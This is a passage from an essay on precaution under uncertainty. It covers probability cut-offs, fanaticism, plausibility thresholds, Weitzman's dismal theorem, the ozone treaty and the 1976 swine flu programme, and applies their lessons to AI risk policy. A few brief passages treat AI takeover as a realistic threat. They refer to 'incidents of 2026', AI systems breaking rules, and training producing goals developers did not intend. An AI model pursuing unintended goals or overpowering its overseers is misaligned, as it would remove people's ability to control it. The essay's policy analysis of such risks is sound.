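Perhaps people should ignore probabilities below some cut-off, which would let Pascal refuse to give his wallet to a mugger who promises a vast but extremely improbable reward. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this rule and calls it "Nicolausian discounting", after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* notes that it is tempting to disregard a probability of around 10⁻²⁰ whatever the consequences.

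It is unclear where to put the cut-off. The naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000 in the eighteenth century, and the mathematician Émile Borel later suggested one in a million. A one-in-100,000 chance of extinction would count in full under Borel's cut-off but be ignored under Buffon's. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who ignore chances below a cut-off are also indifferent to how small those chances are and how bad the outcome would be. With a cut-off of one in a million, a government would have no reason to spend even $1 to cut a risk of extinction from one in two million to one in two billion.

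Beckstead and Thomas add that any outcome can fall below the cut-off if people describe it in enough detail. Ten happy years, for example, could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable. They suggest ignoring the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes instead. Even then, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cut-off would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

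Governments would also have to decide whether the cut-off applies to the whole risk or to the amount by which a precaution reduces it. Suppose a programme cuts the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, and officials assess it in 20 equal stages. Each stage cuts the risk by one in two million, so under Borel's cut-off they would reject every stage, even though they would have considered the programme as a whole. If the cut-off applies only to the whole risk, it would not rule out a measure that barely reduces a serious danger.

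Someone could instead accept recklessness, which philosophers also call fanaticism. Petra Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, shows that it follows from several plausible principles, but also that it can lead people to waste money. For example, a player might toss a coin until it lands heads, with the prize in happy lives doubling with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a fanatic prefers playing the game to any prize it could produce. If she holds a ticket for a version that gives one extra life, then once she knows her prize, she will pay $100 to exchange it for a chance to play the ordinary game. She can foresee this, so she will pay $50 beforehand to make the exchange impossible, even though she could have kept the ticket for nothing.

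In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rational people may differ in how they treat extreme risks, but that in real circumstances they must very often rank options by expected value, even when that gives great weight to probabilities that seem small. They may do otherwise only in sufficiently extreme cases. If he is right, a government can't dismiss a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe just because it sounds small, but it still needs some reason to think the chance is one in 10,000 and not one in 10 quadrillion.

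### When a danger is realistic

Defenders of the precautionary principle exclude far-fetched dangers by setting a plausibility threshold, the minimum evidence a feared outcome needs before it may enter a decision. Gardiner requires outcomes to be "realistic", and the philosopher Henry Shue calls the condition an "anti-paranoia requirement". In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Hopster (2021) accepts that a greater harm justifies precaution on weaker evidence, but only once the evidence has passed the threshold. He gives the example of the fear that 5G phone networks will damage people's health, which lacks a credible scientific basis and so doesn't justify precaution, however severe the imagined harm. The same rule excludes the mugger's offer, because raising it adds no evidence that he has the powers he claims.

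But the threshold seems to require a probability, which is missing. Hopster replies that the probability is unclear, not absent. People with enough evidence to call a danger a real possibility could in principle express that evidence as a rough probability. The evidence can include an understood mechanism, independent lines of research, agreement among good experts and historical precedents. It also matters whether scientists should expect surprises from the system. None of these requires a calculation, but a speaker who calls a danger realistic is claiming, roughly, that its probability is above some minimum.

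Doubt about a model can raise or lower the estimated probability of a danger. In one of Hopster's examples, a climate model gives an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, but the model may be wrong. He proposes multiplying the probability by the chance that the assessment is correct, provided the outcome is already the worst realistic one. With 50% confidence in the model, this gives 9%. But this calculation assumes that the ice sheet can't start to collapse by 2050 if the model is wrong. If the chance would be 10% in that case, the overall probability is 14%, and if it would be 30%, the overall probability is 24%.

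Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, though it could also be an existential risk. It is plausible that sending radio messages to other stars makes an invasion more likely than staying silent. This directional claim involves huge stakes but clearly fails the threshold, because nobody has found aliens, let alone evidence that they could reach Earth or would want to attack it.

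Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years. Black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, so the physicists also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived even though they are dense enough to stop such black holes. This gave them strong evidence against the danger without needing a record of past accelerator disasters.

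The physicists' argument could still contain a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's warning that the chance of error in an assessment "often dominates in low-probability, high-consequence risks". Suppose the argument, if sound, puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that it has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were. The overall risk is then about one in a million, which is 1,000 times higher because of a guess about possible errors. Any argument might be flawed, so if this kind of doubt were enough to justify precaution, any imaginable disaster would qualify. A sensible threshold therefore requires some evidence for the danger, and the accelerator risk does not meet it.

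AI takeover has much better support than either, including a plausible mechanism, the concern of many experts and the incidents of 2026. Nobody has observed superhuman AI systems coexisting safely with the people who built them, so there is also no equivalent of the cosmic rays. By Hopster's criteria, AI takeover is a real possibility, though the step from breaking rules to overpowering humanity is still supported mostly by argument.

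A danger that passes the threshold should count in the decision, but passing doesn't determine how much to spend. Hopster requires precautions to be proportionate and to do no more harm than the danger they address. He also says that if a catastrophe's probability could realistically be anywhere from 0.001% to 10%, defenders of precaution should focus on 10%. For a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $100 million at 0.001% and $1 trillion at 10%. Focusing on the higher figure makes a precaution worth up to 10,000 times as much, so the upper bound needs its own evidence, as it did under minimax regret.

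### Paying against every disaster

Critics of Pascal's wager have long replied that there are many possible gods. One might reward belief with eternal happiness, but another might reward honest doubt in the same way, so the wager supports neither belief nor doubt. The same problem arises for precaution, because there are many possible dangers. Anyone who pays to prevent AI takeover merely because it is possible and would be terrible must also pay to prevent alien invasions and runaway black holes.

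Some of the possible disasters would result from the precaution itself. Suppose a halt to AI development lowers the probability of extinction by a because it prevents a takeover, and raises it by b because it delays medicines that could stop a pandemic. It is worth its cost when

(a − b) × L > C.

As L grows, the cost C matters less, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether a is larger than b. If a is one in a billion and b is two in a billion, the astronomical stakes that seemed to justify the halt become a reason against it. With no evidence for either number, a tiny change in a guess can reverse the decision. An advocate who relies on huge stakes therefore has to show that the precaution lowers the overall risk of extinction, which is much harder than showing that it lowers the risk from AI.

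Governments that apply a plausibility threshold can rule out the aliens and the black holes, but they still have to compare AI takeover with other dangers that pass it, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman gave this kind of reasoning a mathematical form in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much people should give up today to have one more dollar of consumption in an uncertain future. The answer depends on how poor they might be by then, because an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person. In a standard economic formula, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them.

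Suppose each further halving of future consumption makes a future dollar four times as valuable. If each halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, it adds 4 × 0.1, or 0.4, times as much to the dollar's expected value as the previous one, and the total is finite. If each halving is half as likely as the one before, it adds 4 × 0.5, or 2, times as much, and the total is infinite. Economists say a distribution has a fat tail when the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall this slowly.

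Weitzman showed that ignorance can produce a fat tail. People have to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and no limited amount of data can rule out a much larger spread. In his model, this doubt makes the expected value of a future dollar infinite, so people should be willing to give up almost everything today to protect the future. This result, which he called the dismal theorem, seems to make missing error bars an argument for unlimited precaution.

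The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay an unlimited amount to avoid an infinitesimal chance of losing all its consumption, and no real society behaves like this. The second condition lets the stakes grow without limit, which the mugger's argument also requires.

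Weitzman limited the possible loss by putting a value on human survival, so he did not recommend infinite spending, but the amount worth spending then depends heavily on that value. Suppose, as a deliberately pessimistic example, that there is a 50% chance that consumption stays the same, a 25% chance that it halves, a 12.5% chance that it halves twice, and so on. If it can't fall below 1/32 of today's level, a future dollar is worth about 48 of today's. If it can fall to 1/1,024, a future dollar is worth about 1,500. The two cases differ only in how bad the worst outcome can be, which data from ordinary years can't determine.

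Weitzman also listed about half a dozen other possible disasters besides climate change, among them runaway computer systems and "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that some people feared an accelerator might produce. He thought climate change was the more serious threat, but admitted that this might be little more than intuition. He could not use his theorem to rank them, because it places the same unlimited value on avoiding any disaster that meets its conditions.

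## What regulators knew when they acted on the ozone layer

People who want governments to act on uncertain warnings often cite the ozone layer. In 1987, 24 countries signed a treaty to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then in refrigerators, spray cans and thousands of other products. Nobody had yet proved that these chemicals were thinning the ozone layer. Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the dangers rested on "scientific theories rather than on proven facts".

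His description makes the treaty sound like a costly precaution based on a directional claim. Whether it was one depends on how much the theories predicted about the size of the danger and how much the treaty cost.

### Molina and Rowland's mechanism

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, ten to fifty kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that damages DNA and causes skin cancer. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could go on destroying ozone for decades, but scientists thought there was very little chlorine at that height. A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified a large source of it. Their mechanism has four steps:

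1. CFCs are inert near the ground. Rain doesn't wash them out and other chemicals don't break them down, so some last for more than a century.
2. They drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, forms more ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

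The chlorine comes out unchanged and can repeat the process from the third step. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, an article from the time, says each molecule of chlorine destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, while IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* gives more than 100,000. At either rate, a trace of CFCs could matter. Because CFCs last so long, the ozone layer would take decades to recover after people stopped releasing them.

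Molina and Rowland predicted the size of the ozone loss as well as its direction. They estimated that continued CFC releases would destroy 7% to 13% of the ozone, though accounts differ on how soon. Resources gives the period as within 15 years, while Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), which is sceptical of the scare, gives it as within 100. The longer period fits better with the slow losses that the US National Academy of Sciences calculated two years after their prediction.

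### The aerosol ban

The Academy reported in September 1976 that continued CFC releases at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy between 2% and 20% of stratospheric ozone, with a best estimate of about 7%. The loss would begin at about 0.1% a year and reach 3.5% after 50 years. Past releases had probably destroyed about 0.5% already, but nobody could check, because ozone levels naturally vary by up to 5% in either direction.

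The Academy thought some regulation would almost certainly be necessary, but added that "neither the needed timing nor the needed severity can be reasonably specified today". It saw little harm in waiting up to two years for better measurements. It calculated that halving CFC releases in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of 1%. More than a century later, the delay might be causing fewer than five deaths a year.

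US agencies started to act within a month anyway. The Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban CFCs in hair sprays and deodorants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would phase out the non-essential uses it controlled. A federal task force had already concluded that restrictions would be necessary unless new evidence removed the cause for concern, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep using CFCs. Japan and most European countries preferred to wait.

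Acting early was defensible because the precaution was cheap. Non-essential sprays accounted for more than half of the world's CFC releases, and home refrigerators for less than 1%. Manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbon propellants, which cost less but burn easily, or to hand pumps, which give a coarser spray. Many consumers had already stopped buying the sprays, and Benedick said in a 2001 address to physicists that the American market for them collapsed before any regulation took effect.

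Writing the rules took most of the two years that the Academy thought regulators could wait, and the ban on all but essential aerosols came in March 1978. This was seven years before the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, although IISD's history places the ban afterward. The ban reduced CFC use in American sprays by about 95%. The predicted ozone loss was at least 2%, and the ban's drawback was the inconvenience of using a pump, so regulators could reasonably act without knowing whether the true figure was 2% or 20%.

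Congress had meanwhile set a plausibility threshold for regulation. Under 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, EPA could regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and thereby endanger public health or welfare. EPA did not have to prove that a substance was depleting ozone, as it explained in the Federal Register (1987), but it did have to take account of feasibility and cost.

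### Ten years of changing estimates

The Academy revised its forecast three times over the next eight years:

| Academy report | Predicted eventual loss of ozone | Action that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% (range 2–20%) | US ban on most CFC aerosols, 1978 |
| 1979 | 16.5% | EPA discussed a freeze on CFC production in 1980 but did not impose one |
| 1982 | 5–9% | No new US limits |
| 1984 | 2–4% | International convention on research, without limits, 1985 |

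The central estimate more than doubled in three years. It then fell to 7% and later to 3%, if we take the midpoints of the last two ranges. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the 1979 panel expected half of the 16.5% loss within 30 years, and that a British government report called the significance of such estimates doubtful because scientists understood too little.

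Most of the changes in the forecast came from chemistry, as laboratories remeasured the speeds of important reactions and modellers added reactions they had missed. Peter Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes in the stratosphere, and notes that most models used about 150 of them or fewer. An error in a few important ones could change the forecast a great deal.

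The scientists were open about their uncertainty. The Academy's 1979 report, *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Halocarbons* (National Research Council), has one appendix on how it treated uncertainty and another analysing the uncertainty in the long-run forecast. For the Academy's 1982 report, *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (National Research Council), EPA asked the committees to concentrate on biological harm. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Academy estimated in 1982 that each 1% of ozone lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer. Combined with a predicted loss of 5% to 9%, this gives a wide range of 60,000 to 270,000 cases.

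For a time, scientists weren't even sure that the ozone layer would get thinner. Carbon dioxide and methane were also building up in the atmosphere, which could both offset some of the damage from CFCs. Once modellers included several gases together, the expected change in total ozone shrank, and Reason says that by 1984 the Academy had concluded that total ozone might increase. The directional claim that CFCs destroy ozone was as sound as before, but it didn't establish whether the ozone layer would get thinner or thicker overall.

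The lower forecasts made the problem seem less urgent, as did world CFC use, which was roughly constant in the early 1980s. But after 1983, production grew by about 5% a year. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, promising to cooperate on research and monitoring, but they could not agree on limits.

### The hole in the models

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica between September and November had fallen by about 40%. No model had predicted anything like it. The Academy's latest forecast was an eventual worldwide loss of 2% to 4%.

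Benedick later explained the collapse as a threshold effect. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about three times that level without any visible effect on ozone, but when it passed two parts per billion, the seasonal collapse began. Anyone who had judged the danger from the earlier record would have concluded that more chlorine was probably safe.

In 1987 the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still unsettled. Benedick recalls that most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have a natural explanation. Thirty years of measurements had not shown a statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the few available measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease. The models predicted no global depletion for at least another 20 years if emissions stayed at their existing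 level.

The lack of a measured loss was weak evidence of safety because the measurements were not yet precise enough to rule out the loss that theory predicted. One study found that total ozone had fallen between 1970 and 1983 by 0.003% per decade, plus or minus 1.2%. This was consistent with no change, but also with a loss of about 1% per decade, the initial rate the Academy had forecast in 1976.

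Some direct evidence also supported the theory. At a height of about 40 kilometres, ozone had fallen by 0.2% to 0.3% a year during the 1970s, and increases lower down had offset the loss. EPA considered both findings consistent with the models. Atmospheric concentrations of the two most common CFCs were rising by 5% a year, so the chemicals were accumulating as Molina and Rowland had expected.

### Montreal and after

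Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels from about mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of those levels from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. It also froze the use of three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from about 1992. The treaty could take effect only when at least 11 countries representing two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, which reduced the risk that a few countries would pay for a precaution that the rest undermined.

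Proof of the cause came soon after the signing. An expedition was flying instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere while the negotiators were finishing their work. About two weeks after the signing, it reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel that had reanalysed all the earlier measurements concluded that CFCs and halons had caused the hole. It also found that ozone had declined by a small but significant amount over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986.

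These findings showed that the treaty was too weak. If countries stabilised the chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere, the Antarctic hole would still return every year indefinitely. Chlorine had to fall from three parts per billion to two or less, but a 50% cut in CFC use would still have added chlorine each year.

But the treaty already provided for a review. Expert panels reported to governments before a June 1990 meeting, and the United Nations Environment Programme's summary of their reports noted that four major discoveries since the signing had each increased concern. Governments then agreed to phase out CFCs and later added other chemicals, expanding the list from eight to more than 90. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) reports that countries have now eliminated almost all use of nearly 100 gases.

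Hydrofluorocarbons, one of the replacements, do very little damage to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments had not considered this when companies adopted them, and added them to the treaty in 2016. The precaution had an unforeseen harmful effect, as precautions can, but the review process gave governments a way to deal with it.

### What the treaty had to achieve to be worth its cost

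The Reagan administration argued over the treaty before signing it. Reagan was generally hostile to regulation, but an internal White House cost-benefit analysis helped settle the dispute in favour of controls, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), which introduces declassified documents.

In May 1987, four months before the Montreal Protocol was signed, officials were using figures that projected that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths in the United States among people then alive or born by 2075. They valued this at $1,328 billion, or about $1.3 million per death. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, valued at $106 billion. Industry estimated that a freeze would cost the country about $1 billion in total by 2000.

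The break-even test is easy to apply here because the analysts had already estimated the harm that each cut would prevent, which corresponds to e × L in the formula. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the forecast is either right or completely wrong. Dividing the cost by the benefit then gives the probability of its being right at which the controls are just worth buying. The industry figure covers only a freeze, and only until 2000, so the test should also include much higher costs:

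| Measure | Forecast benefit | Break-even if it costs $1 billion | If it costs $10 billion | If it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20% cut | $1,328 billion | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| Further 30% cut | $106 billion | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94% |

By 1987, laboratory evidence and measured ozone losses at 40 kilometres supported the theory, which also offered a possible explanation for the still unexplained ozone hole. It would have been hard to defend putting the theory's probability below 1%, or even below 10%. The first two stages were therefore worth adopting even if they cost 100 times the industry's estimate for a freeze. On these figures, the case for the further 30% cut was weaker, and the cut would not have been clearly worthwhile at $100 billion.

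A figure such as 992,900 deaths is falsely precise, but the decision didn't depend on its precision. If the true number had been 10,000, about 99% lower, the benefit would still have been about $13 billion, and an official could still have favoured a freeze at the cost industry gave.

The forecast did depend on an assumption about how fast CFC use would grow without a treaty. Haas cites calculations in which growth of 2.5% a year led to 90% more harm to health than growth of 1.2%. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) assumed that use would grow until 2050 and predicted that the world would lose at least half its ozone by 2100. Its forecast is so much higher than the Academy's because the Academy assumed steady releases. EPA published the final version in August 1988, after the Senate had approved the treaty, but its draft of December 1987 had also concluded that the benefits far exceeded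 the costs under virtually all the assumptions it examined.

In the final version, the strictest controls reduced the loss of ozone in 2100 from 50% to about 1%. They also prevented 3.7 million deaths from skin cancer, and EPA valued the skin-cancer benefits at $3.5 trillion. Other benefits were much smaller, with crop protection worth at most about $28 billion and fish protection at most about $7 billion.

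We can use these figures to check whether the treaty would have been worthwhile under far less alarming assumptions. Suppose that CFC use would not have grown and that the Academy's lowest forecast, an eventual ozone loss of 2%, was correct. Halving CFC use might then save about one percentage point of ozone. If every point were worth the same, each of the 49 points saved in EPA's estimate would be worth about $70 billion. That is only a fiftieth of EPA's total, but 70 times what industry expected a freeze to cost by 2000. The comparison is rough, because a 50% cut costs more than a freeze and the costs continue after 2000, but the treaty could have cost much more than industry expected and still been worthwhile.

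In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute published to oppose climate regulation, Lieberman disputes both that the treaty was a successful use of the precautionary principle and that it achieved its aims at minimal cost. He is right to question the second claim, because an estimate made before a treaty doesn't prove what the treaty ended up costing. But to reverse the result, critics would need to show that the costs were many times higher than expected or that the harm was a tiny fraction of the forecast.

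### Was the claim ever merely directional?

Benedick is right that governments acted before they had proof, but by his account they knew more than the direction of the risk. In his 2001 address he called the theory behind the ozone negotiations "robust" and said the probable consequences of depletion were "strikingly clear" to the negotiators. He thought the timing, location and severity of the harm from climate change were still much less certain.

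The warning about CFCs included numbers from the beginning. Chemists could measure in a laboratory how fast chlorine reacts with ozone, and modellers could use those rates to calculate the ozone loss. Researchers could also use instruments to test the theory's predictions that CFCs would reach the stratosphere intact and that ozone would decline first at certain heights. If CFCs had broken down near the ground, the theory would have been wrong.

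If regulators had known only that CFCs destroy some ozone, nobody could have made the 1987 calculations or estimated whether the treaty would prevent one death or a million. Regulators might still have banned CFC hair sprays, because the substitutes were cheap, but they would have had little basis for choosing a 50% cut in the chemicals used to refrigerate food.

The ranges were still poor guides to what happened. By the early 1990s, according to the environmental group NRDC, average ozone levels over the United States had dropped by 3.5% to 5.5% since 1979. In 1976 the Academy had expected a global loss of 3.5% to take 50 years. A regional figure is not directly comparable with a global one, and CFC use had not stayed at its 1973 level, but the losses clearly came earlier than expected. The Academy's range had narrowed from 18 percentage points in 1976 to two in 1984. The narrower range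 was more misleading because it reflected a better understanding of the reactions in the models but not the possibility that the models were missing something important.

Error bars can be wrong and can make a danger look smaller than it is, which is a problem for people who demand them before acting. This doesn't mean the truth is usually worse than the forecast, since the 1979 estimate of 16.5% looked too high within three years. The models were right throughout about the direction of the effect of CFCs, and the treaty was a good decision because its benefits exceeded its costs across almost the whole range of effect sizes that scientists considered possible.

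The case for precaution against AI catastrophe also has a mechanism, and researchers can test parts of it, such as whether training produces goals that developers didn't intend. But it has no measured quantity comparable to a reaction rate. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% came from varying his own judgments, whereas the Academy's ranges came largely from uncertainty in measured quantities. AI also has no equivalent of the decline at 40 kilometres, which was a small, early version of the predicted harm that matched a calculation in size. The incidents of 2026 more closely resemble the ozone hole of 1985, in that both were real and alarming but people disagreed about what they implied.

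### What made action affordable

CFCs had substitutes, though not for every use. In 1987, governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union maintained that alternatives did not exist or cost too much. Many alternatives appeared only after the treaty created a market for them. For example, the telephone company AT&T worked with a Florida citrus grower on a new solvent for cleaning circuit boards, and Greenpeace joined a former East German company to develop refrigerators without CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had its own commercial reasons to support a phase-out.

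Safer substitutes for general AI exist only for some purposes. A hospital could use a narrow system that reads scans instead of a general one that can also write software and make plans. But nobody has a safer product that would do everything companies hope to get from superhuman AI, so a ban would give up some of those benefits, whereas the CFC treaty largely preserved the benefits of CFCs. The ozone case suggests that a credible limit can encourage companies to develop alternatives, although chemists already had reason to believe other refrigerants were possible.

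The small number of producers also made regulation easier. EPA believed that only seven companies made the controlled chemicals in the United States and that fewer than 20 firms or individuals imported or exported them. It could regulate these companies instead of millions of people with refrigerators, and it planned to give each company a tradable quota. Regulators of advanced AI have a similar advantage for now, because only a small number of companies can train the most capable models. Their advantage is less secure because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, whereas CFC producers had to manufacture every kilogram they sold.

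The staged cuts gave companies several years to adjust, and each stage brought some protection, because every kilogram of CFCs kept out of the air meant less chlorine in the stratosphere. Governments could also limit AI in stages, for example by requiring stricter safeguards at each level of capability. As with a partial halt, they could not count on protection in proportion to the restrictions. They would also need a measurable quantity to limit. The treaty weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so regulators could add up different CFCs and compare the total with a limit. Regulators can measure the computing power used to train a model, but nobody knows how much risk each unit of it adds.

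Scheduled reviews would be the easiest feature of the Montreal Protocol for an AI agreement to copy. Expert panels could report every year or two, and governments could commit in advance to reconsidering the limits. Benedick describes the protocol as a process for narrowing uncertainty and adjusting the controls to match. Those adjustments made the treaty work even though its original cuts were inadequate.

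Ozone loss was gradual enough for scientists to measure it and for governments to strengthen the Montreal Protocol before most of the damage occurred. The loss was also slowly reversible. IISD cites projections that the ozone layer will recover over most of the northern hemisphere in the 2030s and over Antarctica later this century. Governments could strengthen an inadequate AI agreement in the same way only if the danger also grew slowly and had visible early effects.

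## Swine flu and mirror bacteria, two warnings without agreed probabilities

People cite the ozone treaty because the warning behind it came true. Writers who want lessons about precaution usually start from harms that happened and work back to the early signs. In the volume that preceded the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), for example, researchers selected known hazards and asked whether governments could have acted early enough to prevent the damage.

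A warning that doesn't come true leaves no victims, so fewer people write about it. Suppose ten of every 100 warnings come true, and people remember all ten but only one in ten of the other 90. They will remember ten true warnings and nine false ones, and conclude that warnings are right more than half the time.

The record can also mislead in the opposite direction. When a precaution works, the disaster doesn't happen, so people know what they spent but have no proof that they needed to spend it.

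It is fairer to use a list of warnings compiled without regard to how they turned out. Allan Mazur did roughly this in a book described in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He judged 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, collected by an earlier researcher, against a generation of later evidence. He found 18 valid warnings and 13 false ones. Even this list leaves out warnings that caused no public controversy.

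Warnings about flu have a mixed record too. The risk-communication specialist Peter Sandman recalls in his *Pandemic Flu and Other Infectious Diseases Index* that in 2004 many experts thought a catastrophic bird flu pandemic might be close. Ten years later, it had not happened. A swine flu pandemic did arrive in 2009, but it was mild.

### What the experts told President Ford

The best-documented false alarm about flu began in January 1976 at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. Several recruits fell ill, and one died after refusing hospital treatment and going on an overnight march. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a swine flu virus in four of them, including the man who died. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and people under 50 were unlikely to have antibodies to it. Tests suggested that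 up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but investigators found no human-to-human transmission anywhere else in the world.

At the request of the next administration's health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed what followed from files and interviews in *The Swine Flu Affair*. On 10 March, CDC's advisory committee on immunisation agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most members seem to have privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, although one leading virologist at the meeting thought a pandemic very likely. They regarded these figures as personal judgments, not scientific facts, so they didn't discuss them. Few expected the virus to be as deadly as in 1918, but none felt able to promise that it would be mild.

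David Sencer, CDC's director, then wrote a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and asked for a "go or no go" decision on vaccinating the whole country. When David Mathews, the health secretary, heard about the danger on 15 March, he asked, "What's the probability?" and an official answered, "Unknown."

Mathews later explained that he took "unknown" to mean at least that the probability was greater than zero, which he said was "enough for action if you know in time". He also thought that voters would never forgive a government that had declined to act because the chance was only 2% or 5%. His first reason is almost exactly the disputed decision rule that a probability of unknown size can justify costly precaution.

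The same day, Mathews wrote to the White House budget director that "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976". Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some committee members may have had separate odds in mind for the virus spreading and for it being as severe as in 1918. A 2% chance of each gives one chance in 2,500 of both. Within five days, Mathews was predicting as certain an outcome that some members may have thought this unlikely.

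President Gerald Ford received no better estimate of the risk. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, declined to give a number, though he once offered "one to 99". On 24 March Ford met a group of scientists, asked for a show of hands, and then asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, but one participant later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real. Ford announced the programme that afternoon and asked Congress for $135 million.

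### Forty million vaccinations and no epidemic

Vaccinations started on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, twice as many as any earlier flu campaign in the country. The epidemic never came, and the government suspended the vaccinations on 16 December because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare condition that often causes paralysis and can be fatal.

Hansen and Tickner describe the harm from the vaccination campaign in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency. By mid-December, the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, including six deaths. The condition affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At that rate, 40 million vaccinations would lead to 200 to 400 cases.

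The federal health department spent over $100 million on the campaign, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The government paid $83 million in compensation, or perhaps $100 million including legal costs. The total was around $225 million, well above the original budget.

### Where a number or a stopping rule could have helped

If the committee had stated its odds, Ford's advisers could have used the break-even test. The 1957 flu pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the economy $7 billion, including the cost of the deaths. If vaccination would have prevented half the losses from a similar pandemic, a $135 million programme would break even at a pandemic probability of about 4%. That is within the committee's private range, so an official using the test would have funded the programme at 20% but not at 2%.

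However, the $7 billion figure assumes a low value of life, at most $100,000 per death. If officials had valued each life at $1 million, preventing 35,000 deaths would have been worth $35 billion, and the break-even probability would have fallen to about 0.4%. Every figure in the committee's range would then have supported the programme. A stated probability might therefore have confirmed the decision to buy the vaccine, but it would still have made it harder to tell the budget director that a million Americans were going to die.

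A stopping rule could have made more difference, because officials treated making the vaccine and giving it as a single decision. Manufacturers needed an answer within about two weeks to secure the eggs in which they grew the vaccine, but vaccinations did not have to begin for months. Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, asked what developments in the disease and the preparations would lead them to stop and stockpile the vaccine instead. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered him.

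CDC had reasons to prefer immediate vaccination. The vaccine took two weeks to bring immunity, while the disease developed within a few days of infection, and air travellers could spread it across the country. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking the army whether it could vaccinate everyone in two to four weeks, which might have made stockpiling practical. Nobody followed up on this either, though logistics officers could probably have given a useful estimate. Vaccine accounted for $100 million of CDC's $134 million request, so a stockpile would have saved little of the planned budget, but unless the disease appeared, it would have avoided the side effects and lawsuits.

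The government could have announced in March that it would begin vaccinating only after a confirmed outbreak outside Fort Dix. Suppose an official started with a 10% chance of a pandemic and guessed that a coming pandemic had an 80% chance of causing another outbreak by October. If the official had heard of none by then, he should have lowered the probability of a pandemic to about 2%. Experiments were also reassuring. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and an American study of monkeys suggested that it would cause only mild illness.

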